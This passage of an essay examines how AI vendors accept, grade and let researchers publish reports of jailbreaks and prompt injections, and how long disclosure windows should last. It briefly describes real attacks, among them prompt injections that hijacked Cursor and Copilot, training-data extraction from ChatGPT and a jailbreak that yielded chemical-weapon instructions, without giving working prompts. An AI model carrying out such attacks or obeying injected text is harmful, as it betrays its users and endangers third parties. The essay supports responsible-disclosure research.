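The numbers are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention an attack may still accept a report about it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues call such vendors "silent" and count 115 of them. They classify another 46 as proactive and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive vendors are the 96 without a reporting channel and seven that refuse all AI reports.

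Vendors were most willing to accept a problem when they defined it by its consequences. Most companies will treat a prompt injection that exposes another customer's files as a security bug, whatever technique it uses. Authors are therefore more likely to get a response if they report the harm they demonstrated instead of just naming the technique.

Among vendors whose policies explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Much of the academic debate is about the difficulty of fixing models, but vendors gave that reason less often than doubt about whether the problem matters.

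### What the large developers accept

The next table covers five large developers. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on the companies' own policies. Those for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rely on Piao and colleagues, on Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and on the survey of reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | Security bugs | Jailbreaks | Other model behaviour |
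|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Biology bounty, or case by case if they could cause real harm | Hijacked agents and other risks of abuse |
| Anthropic | Yes | By email, or through separate biology and cyber programmes | By email |
| Google | Yes | No, only feedback inside the product | Three of four kinds of prompt attack |
| Meta | Yes | No | Some attacks on models, but not harmful content |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | By email, outside the bounty | By email, outside the bounty |

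OpenAI has widened its rules since Piao and colleagues collected their data. At that time, it argued that model problems did not suit a bounty because they were not separate flaws it could fix directly. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. One example is text that lets an attacker reliably take over another user's agent, a model that carries out tasks for that user.

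Most jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's bug bounty programme. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI excludes those that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak without knowing how to stop it might therefore not qualify.

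OpenAI has also run short bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop app, and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions. Applications closed on 22 June, two months after they opened.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's main bug bounty covers only its infrastructure and code. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic asks people to report them by email with enough detail for staff to repeat the attack. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) sets out the same arrangement but gives a different email address. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that this confuses even experienced researchers.

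Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because they are hard to fix and also because, according to the policy that Piao and colleagues quote, a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The second reason makes sense if a bounty is meant to protect one customer from another. It is less convincing when the user is trying to build a weapon, because the people in danger aren't using the product.

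### When the finder may publish

Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But under its bounty rules, finders must not tell anyone else about a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for allowing publication.

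When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch if that comes sooner. A flaw in a model may take longer to deal with than a bug in a program, which could justify a longer period, but not an unlimited one.

The ban on telling third parties is awkward for conferences because reviewers are third parties. Taken literally, it prevents authors from submitting their paper, even to a confidential venue, before Anthropic has answered. OpenAI creates a similar problem by asking finders of security bugs not to "share or publicize" the details while it works on a fix. Both companies are presumably worried about leaks and might well agree to confidential review if authors asked. It would help if they said so in their policies.

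The biology bounties are much stricter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use or publish anything they submit, indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from OpenAI, whose NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

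Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biology questions and sometimes lets them test unreleased safeguards. Publishing the questions or details of the safeguards could help an attacker. There is less reason to hide a jailbreak that no longer works, though a detailed description might help someone find a variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let participants tell governments and other affected developers.

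Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which make a model help with hacking. Anthropic set up the programme for Claude Fable 5 when it made the model available again after the US government's shutdown. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other vendors, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. It shows that a company can take reports of dangerous jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic became more open here because of government pressure, not because the risk is different.

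### Protection from legal action

A researcher who attacks a company's system may break its terms of use or the law. Many vendors therefore offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their disclosure policy. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. That comes to roughly 54 vendors, or a fifth of the whole sample, including companies without a policy.

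Anthropic makes this promise to researchers who act in good faith, but reserves the sole right to decide who qualifies. To be presumed to act in good faith under the 2025 policy, a researcher must, among other things, wait for written notice before telling anyone else. Authors who publish before receiving it could therefore lose their protection.

Jailbreak researchers are in an even less certain position. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from the 2025 policy but invites people in the same document to report jailbreaks by email. It's unclear whether those people get the safe harbor or have to follow the publication rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output violates developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

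OpenAI promised a safe harbor for research within its guidelines in the July 2024 terms of its security bounty. SecurityWeek reports that the newer safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions. The safe harbor should therefore cover someone who shows that an agent can be hijacked, but perhaps not someone who tests a kind of jailbreak that OpenAI excludes.

Piao and colleagues count safe harbors across all vendors but do not list them by company. Longpre and colleagues say that Google's AI programme allows public disclosure but not anonymous reports, and their survey does not cover Meta or SpaceXAI. Anyone planning to attack a model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI should first read the company's current terms on publication and legal action.

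### The complaint about jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no good way to report jailbreaks. They object to the lack of reporting channels, to NDAs without an end date, and to vendors grading the severity of reports about their own products.

Their evidence for missing reporting channels includes two tests of their own. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated response. They also tried Google's feedback tools. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or report illegal content, but they can't describe the method that produced it, and Google doesn't promise to act.

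One email and two feedback forms show that a researcher with a serious finding can follow the official route and have no idea whether anybody has read the report, though they don't show how these companies handle reports in general. If a conference asked for proof that the vendor knew about the attack, the researcher could prove only that they had sent a message.

Anthropic's policies give an address for reporting jailbreaks, which researchers can use without joining a programme or signing anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to a developer. The response to a report may still be unsatisfactory. In their experience, drawing attention to a finding took personal contacts at the companies, which most researchers don't have.

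They also suggest that some vendors may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

The complaint about grading is easier to confirm. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide, at its sole discretion, what to pay for a biology jailbreak. In its 2024 security terms, OpenAI also reserved the right to change a report's priority, though it promised to explain any downgrade in detail. Severity affects the payment, and a vendor that considers a flaw minor also has less reason to fix it quickly.

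Anthropic has since drafted a public scale for cyber jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results to get a level from 0 to 4:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
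- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and scores 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

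A public scale is an improvement because it lets outsiders dispute a grade, but this one covers only hacking, and Anthropic still does the scoring for its own programme. On the fourth question, a jailbreak scores nothing if a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score if it is already public. That is a fair way to measure danger, but it means a paper can raise the severity rating of the flaw it describes, and a vendor may cite this as a reason to delay the paper.

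Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals. They also want bounties to stay open all year, as Anthropic's biology programme already does. Both authors find jailbreaks as part of their work, so they would benefit from easier publication and more bounties, but their main factual claims about Anthropic's NDA and grading match the company's own documents.

### When several vendors are affected

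An attack on one model often works on others. Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected organisation and says it will never try to restrict those reports. This is generous, but it leaves the researcher to do all the work. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed had forms with between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories for the same problems. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen companies could spend a day or more on the forms.

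It may also be unclear which company is responsible, because many AI applications run on another company's model and the user may not know whose. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use.

Longpre and other researchers proposed a more general solution at ICML 2025, with standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared centre to coordinate disclosure among the affected companies. The idea grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. The researchers used "flaw" to include safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak would count even if a vendor's security team considered it out of scope. Myers reported in a Stanford University news article that the team planned a prototype website for the reports and was discussing a trial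 of the coordination centre with partners.

The website is now available as FLARE-AI, released in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the site refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
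2. The reporter describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The site produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can process. It doesn't store a copy.
4. The reporter downloads the report and can choose who should receive it. The site suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases based on the description.

A report can go to CERT/CC through VINCE, its platform for handling vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff at CERT/CC and a related AI response team review each report. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a note for users.

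A coordinator helps authors mainly by looking for affected products they don't know about. It can also negotiate a common publication date. CERT/CC already did this for software. FLARE-AI adds a form designed for AI flaws, with fields for details such as the model version and how the reporter accessed it. It also gives ML researchers who may never have heard of CERT/CC a way to reach it. FLARE-AI doesn't give CERT/CC any power to make a vendor respond.

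FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues write that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports from it, so authors should confirm that each vendor has received their report. They should also check the suggested recipients, because incident databases exist to inform the public, and sending one an unfixed attack could accidentally make it public before the disclosure window ends. There is no evidence yet on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

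Sending a report to a coordinator may also conflict with a vendor's terms. Anthropic lets researchers tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' own services, but its bounty rules make no exception for CERT/CC, which is a third party.

Authors should include their conference dates in any report, including the submission deadline, so that the vendor can plan for them. Of the systems surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

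### When the vendor's procedure forbids the paper

The NeurIPS rule that authors should follow the system owner's procedures works only if those procedures eventually let them publish. Suppose authors report a flaw to Anthropic in March under its bounty rules. The company fixes it in April but never sends the written confirmation they need before publishing, and NeurIPS accepts the paper in September. Publishing would break the company's procedure and therefore the conference's rule. If the authors hold the paper back, the company has blocked peer-reviewed work by not replying.

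This may never have happened. Anthropic says it supports publication, and Carlini's experience with OpenAI shows that a vendor can cooperate with a critical paper. But a conference rule also has to work when a vendor is embarrassed or disorganised, and NeurIPS gives such vendors more control than S&P does, because S&P requires authors to notify the company but not to get its permission. A third of vendors have no reporting channel, and the NeurIPS rule gives authors no procedure for those cases.

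NDAs cause a different problem because no conference can release authors from them. Anthropic gives people in its biology programme free access to a version of its latest model for testing, along with the questions it uses to judge a jailbreak. Someone who wants to study the safeguards has good reasons to join, but the NDA may then prevent them from publishing the results or even showing them to reviewers. Researchers therefore need to decide before signing whether they want to write a paper.

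## How long a disclosure window should last

Researchers who can't rely on the vendor to agree a publication date need their own deadline. The two common choices, 45 and 90 days, come from organisations that report flaws in ordinary software. Each picked a period it thought vendors could meet with some effort.

### Where 45 and 90 days come from

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no vendor has a patch. It announced this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states it in the same words. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects keeping flaws secret until a fix exists, because people who find them often feel they have to publish to make vendors act.

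CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and it negotiates the date with vendors when necessary. A weakness in a common training method would probably qualify for more time.

The 90-day deadline comes from Google's Project Zero. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Willis (2020), who worked on the policy, adds that attackers had sometimes already found and exploited the same flaws, so a slow fix left users exposed.

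Project Zero has changed its rule several times:

- From February 2015, a vendor could get 14 extra days if it committed to releasing a fix within them. Some vendors release updates monthly, and a deadline could expire two days before the next one.
- In 2021, the team began to wait 30 days after a timely fix before it published the details, as Willis (2021) announced. This "90+30" rule gave users time to install the patch.
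- In July 2025, as Willis (2025) explains, the team began announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw. It named the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gave no technical details.
- On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of 90+30.

Project Zero now publishes vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, and has dropped its 14-day grace period. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

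For now, the change hurts only slow vendors. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave the example of a vendor that releases a patch on day 83 and sees the details published on day 113. Under the new rule, they come out on day 90. For a patch released on day 47, publication moves from day 77 to day 90, which gives the vendor 13 more days unless it asks for earlier publication. Once the deadline is 60 days, the same vendor will have 17 fewer days than under 90+30.

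Google makes some exceptions to its usual deadline. A separate policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and hardware flaws may get extra time. By July 2025, Google had extended the usual deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that Project Zero kept private for 216 days.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

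Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and co-authors tested how publishing a flaw affects vendors' patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, published in 2010. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

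This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but weaker evidence for any particular deadline, because the study measured what happened after publication and a deadline is supposed to get vendors to act before it. The data are also old and include no ML systems.

Project Zero's own figures concern deadlines directly. Between February 2015 and July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule:

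| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

About one flaw in eight was fixed in the two weeks after day 90, which suggests that many vendors worked to the deadline. Project Zero also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years, and another double the frequency of its security updates. But Project Zero had no comparison group, and vendors improved their processes for other reasons in those years. Vendors may also have delayed fixing more serious flaws, reported by researchers who set no deadline, to fix the ones Project Zero reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority.

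### Whether publication leads to more attacks

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that attacks rose sharply and then declined after a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell after it patched one that was already public. Holding back the technical description after a patch therefore offers limited protection.

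Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack that needs several, and building the rest takes skill and money. Attackers who can do this could usually find another flaw without the report.

The argument doesn't carry over well to ML, because a successful jailbreak prompt may be a complete attack that anyone can copy. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer those that need little further work. Its argument has also weakened for software. Silvanovich now warns that large language models (LLMs) help attackers turn a flaw into a working attack much faster.

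### A simple model of the harm

A small model helps to show which assumptions favour a longer window. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let *s* be the harm per day while the flaw is secret, and *p* the harm per day once it is public but not yet fixed. The window lasts *T* days and the vendor fixes the flaw on day *F*. The total harm is then:

harm = *s* · min(*T*, *F*) + *p* · max(0, *F* − *T*)

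The first part counts the days before publication or the fix, whichever comes sooner. The rest counts any days between publication and a later fix.

Suppose *s* = 1 and *p* = 20, so publishing makes an unfixed flaw 20 times as harmful per day. With a 45-day window, the vendor hurries but misses the deadline and finishes the fix on day 60. The harm is 45 + 20 × 15 = 345. With a 90-day window, the vendor works more slowly and finishes on day 80, before publication, so the harm is 80.

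The shorter window would have been better if the vendor had met it. Total harm is 45 if the fix arrives on day 45 and 65 if it arrives on day 46, both below the relaxed vendor's 80, but it reaches 85 on day 47. If the vendor meets the 45-day deadline with probability *q* and otherwise finishes on day 60, the expected harm is 345 − 300*q*, which is below 80 only if *q* is above about 88%.

In this model, if *p* is greater than *s*, shortening the window can't reduce harm unless the fix also comes sooner. A deadline can therefore help only by making the vendor faster. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu reached a related conclusion with a more complete model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). They concluded that a vendor typically takes longer to release a fix than is best for society, so whoever sets the window should shorten it to make the vendor work faster.

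The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row except the last, the vendor still fixes the flaw on day 60 under the 45-day window and on day 80 under the 90-day window.

| Assumption | 45-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 345 | 80 |
| An attacker finds the flaw on day 30, and secret harm rises to 10 a day | 480 | 530 |
| Users can protect themselves after publication, so *p* is 2 | 75 | 80 |
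| No fix within a year | 6,445 | 5,590 |

If others find the flaw, secrecy protects users less. In the second row, the shorter window is better only if the harm after day 30 exceeds about 8.6 a day. A single attacker who uses the flaw sparingly might not cause that much harm, but a criminal group that sells it could.

A public warning helps if users can act on it, for example by turning off a feature. The shorter window is better once *p* falls below about 2.3. If *p* is lower than *s* because most users stop using the vulnerable feature as soon as they hear about the vulnerability, the best window is zero days.

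When no fix ever comes, a longer window only postpones the greater harm that follows publication. Over one year, the 90-day window results in 855 fewer units of harm than the 45-day window, and permanent secrecy would reduce the total to 365 units. This last figure assumes that nobody else finds the flaw for a year and that users gain nothing from knowing about it. If publication let users avoid half of the original harm (*p* = 0.5), immediate publication would result in 182.5 units, half as much as permanent secrecy. Whether to publish an unfixable flaw therefore depends on what a warning would let users do, as well as how much it would help attackers.

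A limited warning may avoid part of this choice. In 2025, Project Zero introduced notices meant to alert companies that build a supplier's component into their own products, so they can prepare to install the fix. Businesses that build on someone else's language model could use a similar notice. Ordinary users would need more detail, such as which feature to disable, and for some ML attacks that detail would reveal the method.

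Another assumption of the model is that all harm stops on the day of the fix. This is roughly right for a hosted chatbot, because the company changes the system for everyone at once, but with software that people install themselves, harm continues until they update.

### What happened in documented ML cases

In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the attack 90 days later in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

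Later in 2023, Carlini and another group found an attack that recovered some of a commercial model's hidden parameters. They reported it to the affected companies and published it in March 2024 as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which won a best paper award at ICML that year.

The table adds three more recent cases. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported an attack on the programming tool Cursor, and the security company Varonis reported one on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Both attacks used text or links to make the assistant act against its user. The third is the chatbot traffic flaw that McDonald and Bar Or reported.

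| Affected system | Vendor told | What the vendor changed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (training data) | 30 August 2023 | ChatGPT began to refuse such requests, as 404 Media reported in December 2023 | 28 November 2023 |
| OpenAI and Google models (parameters) | Late 2023 | Both companies restricted their APIs before publication | 11 March 2024 |
| Cursor | 7 July 2025 | It released a corrected version on 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
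| Chatbots from several providers (traffic) | June 2025 | Some disguised their traffic between August and October 2025 | November 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | End of August 2025 | Microsoft blocked the attack by mid-January 2026 | January 2026 |

Cursor took 22 days to release its fix. Microsoft took about four and a half months, longer than Project Zero's deadline would have allowed, even though it runs Copilot itself and didn't need users to install anything. A company with central control over a model can distribute a fix more easily, but it still has to design and test it.

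A longer window would have made little difference for the parameter attack, since someone else published it a week after Carlini's group did. In the ChatGPT case, at least a month passed between discovery and the report. Users are exposed during that time, but it falls outside the disclosure window, so a rule that sets the window's length should also set when it has to start.

These five cases probably went better than average, because researchers are more likely to publish a clear timeline when the vendor cooperated, and there is no fix date to report when a vendor ignores them. The cases suggest that some companies can deal with a reported ML attack within 90 days, but there are too few to show what is typical.

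### The case for shorter windows in 2026

Silvanovich gives several reasons for shortening Project Zero's deadline, all related to LLMs. Attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and several people are more likely to find the same flaw during the window. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that waiting 30 days after the patch achieves little. Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

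Some evidence suggests that people are rediscovering vulnerabilities more often. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though part of this increase may come from a rise in reports overall. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, the blogger jefftk describes a flaw that two people reported independently within nine hours. He favours very short embargoes because longer ones create a false sense that there is no hurry and limit who can work on a fix.

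This raises *s* in the harm model. If someone else is likely to find a flaw within days, and may be an attacker, keeping it secret for 90 days no longer offers much protection. However, duplicate reports come from people who chose to tell the vendor, so they show that others can find the flaw but don't measure how often criminals do.

Open-source maintainers had raised the question some months earlier. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list on 28 April 2026, Stanley asked whether it still made sense to handle flaws privately when researchers had found them with an LLM. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws. He also worried that maintainers who used LLM services to write fixes might leak the details, because the companies could train later models on them.

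Dahlman (2026) pointed out in reply that the lists already limit private handling to 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for leaks through training to be the main concern. He also questioned whether all AI-found flaws are easy to find. A person can find some by running a small model on a home computer, while others cost a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Attackers can probably find the cheap ones too, but the expensive ones may stay secret for longer.

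Jacob Bachmeyer, also on the list, went further than Stanley and argued that people should treat LLM-discovered flaws as "already publicly known" (quoted in Tarreau, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) listed maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses, as apparently agreeing with Stanley.

Several projects have since shortened their windows without abolishing them. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, called the kernel's policy of immediate disclosure for reports that seem AI-generated "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers. It chose 30 days for flaws reported from August 2026, partly because outside volunteers sometimes write fixes, but only after a flaw has a public CVE identifier, so a 90-day wait only delayed their fixes. CPANSec (2026), the security group for software written in the Perl language, cut its default from 28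 days to 14 so that users could protect themselves sooner, even without a fix.

### The reply that vendors need more time

AI has also increased the number of flaws vendors have to fix. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

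According to Anthropic's published figures, by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or 12%. Some reports were recent, and not all reports need a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 without an outside check. Even so, maintainers are far from fixing everything they receive.

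A shorter deadline doesn't help much with a backlog. Suppose a project receives 50 reports on one day and can fix one flaw every three days. After 30 days it has fixed 10, so a 30-day window makes 40 unfixed flaws public. After 90 days it has fixed 30, so a 90-day window makes 20 public. A tighter deadline can make a team start sooner or drop other work, but it doesn't add maintainers.

Stanley described the projects he works on as "bursting at the seams" even though they allow up to 90 days. Dahlman argued that ending private handling would make matters worse, because each sudden disclosure interrupts people working on something else. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, expects maintainers to eventually burn out and give up.

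When Project Zero consulted vendors, they said they feared that a sudden change to its disclosure deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. The team responded by phasing in the 30-day deadline over more than a year. The phase-in gives vendors time to prepare, but it helps only those that can afford more staff or better tools.

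AI may speed up repairs too. Anthropic told maintainers that models can now help develop fixes, and it sends a candidate patch with its reports when it can. Someone who knows the software still has to check the patch, and that check may be the slowest step.

### What AI companies promise when their models find flaws

Anthropic announced its own shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company thinks that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The 30- and 45-day periods described earlier apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Until then, vendors have 90 days.

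Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also deals with some of the objections. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Silvanovich considers this delay pointless, since attackers can learn the details from the patch.

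OpenAI has no fixed deadline for disclosure. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timing open for the benefit of developers and predicted that the company's models would find more complex flaws that take longer to resolve. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes with the vendor's permission, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor fails to act. Both documents predate the 2026 surge in reports.

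| Organisation | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days, then 30 or 45 from January 2027 |
| OpenAI | No fixed time |
| GNOME | 30 days |
| CPANSec | 14 days by default |

Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero applies one deadline because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The harm model partly supports a single deadline, because making a flaw ten times as severe makes both *s* and *p* ten times as high and leaves the better window unchanged. But a vendor with a long queue may fix serious flaws first, which would make a shorter deadline for those flaws realistic.

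All of these policies concern software flaws, and the reasons behind them apply to some attacks on models better than others. They fit the programs that load and run models, because attackers can search that code with the same tools. A company that hosts its model doesn't release a patch for attackers to study, though attackers can still query the model to see what has changed. Duplicate reports of software flaws also can't be used to estimate how often people rediscover a jailbreak or a way to extract training data. A 30-day window may suit a vendor that only has to update a filter, but Microsoft's experience with Copilot suggests that some vendors would need months longer.

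## Rules a machine-learning conference could adopt, and the arguments for and against

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for disclosure windows at ML conferences, although researchers have proposed other reforms. For example, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes an official way to correct mistakes in published papers. A conference that wanted a disclosure rule would have to assemble one from what other venues already do.

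### Earlier attempts

*3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the 2025 call for papers from IEEE SaTML, allows authors to tell vendors about vulnerabilities during review but does not require them to. SaTML is where one would most expect such a requirement, because new attacks on ML are the first research topic on its list. The permission comes straight after a ban on submitting work that has appeared elsewhere, so it probably exists to reassure authors that a report to a vendor doesn't count as publication. The 2023 call, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives the same permission.

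SaTML's 2025 calendar would have suited a stricter rule. Authors submitted by 27 September 2024, heard the decision on 12 December and had a month to send the final version, which IEEE published immediately. A vendor told of a flaw on the submission date would have had up to 107 days before publication. If authors waited until the discussion with reviewers ended on 5 December, the vendor would have had at most 38 days. SaTML could borrow S&P's disclosure rule, just as S&P based its current policy on authors' use of generative AI on SaTML's.

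Around 2020, the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. They covered any AI research that someone could misuse, not just vulnerabilities.

PAI considered coordinated disclosure as a model and thought the main difficulty was finding someone to notify. Its example was a method for making realistic fake videos, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no vendor to contact. Authors could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking the claims takes effort. Even looking for the right people may reveal that the method exists.

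PAI also listed ways to delay a release. Researchers could wait until protections are in place, release the work in stages, or wait for a specific event, such as another group being about to publish. They could also announce in advance a release date or a date on which they would reconsider.

Some venues now have rules that resemble PAI's recommendations. USENIX holds embargoed papers until an announced date, and NeurIPS asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. But it isn't clear that the recommendations led to either rule. PAI was still collecting ideas when NeurIPS announced that authors must consider the social impact of their work.

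PAI also suggested a pool of experts to advise researchers on difficult publication decisions. NeurIPS has ethics reviewers, but they look at papers flagged after submission, which is too late to advise authors on when to contact a vendor.

### Rules about telling the vendor

The least demanding option is a required disclosure statement. On the submission form, authors say whether their paper describes a vulnerability in a system that other people use. If so, they list whom they told and when, or explain why they told nobody and what they plan to do. Reviewers read the statement with the paper, and the area chair asks for any missing information. The chairs reject papers without a statement, and the conference prints the statement in the final version.

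Security venues already do something similar. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS 2026 requires an ethics appendix from authors whose papers raise potential ethical concerns. IEEE requires every S&P author to fill in an ethics field, even if only with "None", and encourages those who write "None" to explain how they reached that conclusion. An ML conference could use such explanations to distinguish authors who had nobody to notify from those who never considered whether to notify anyone.

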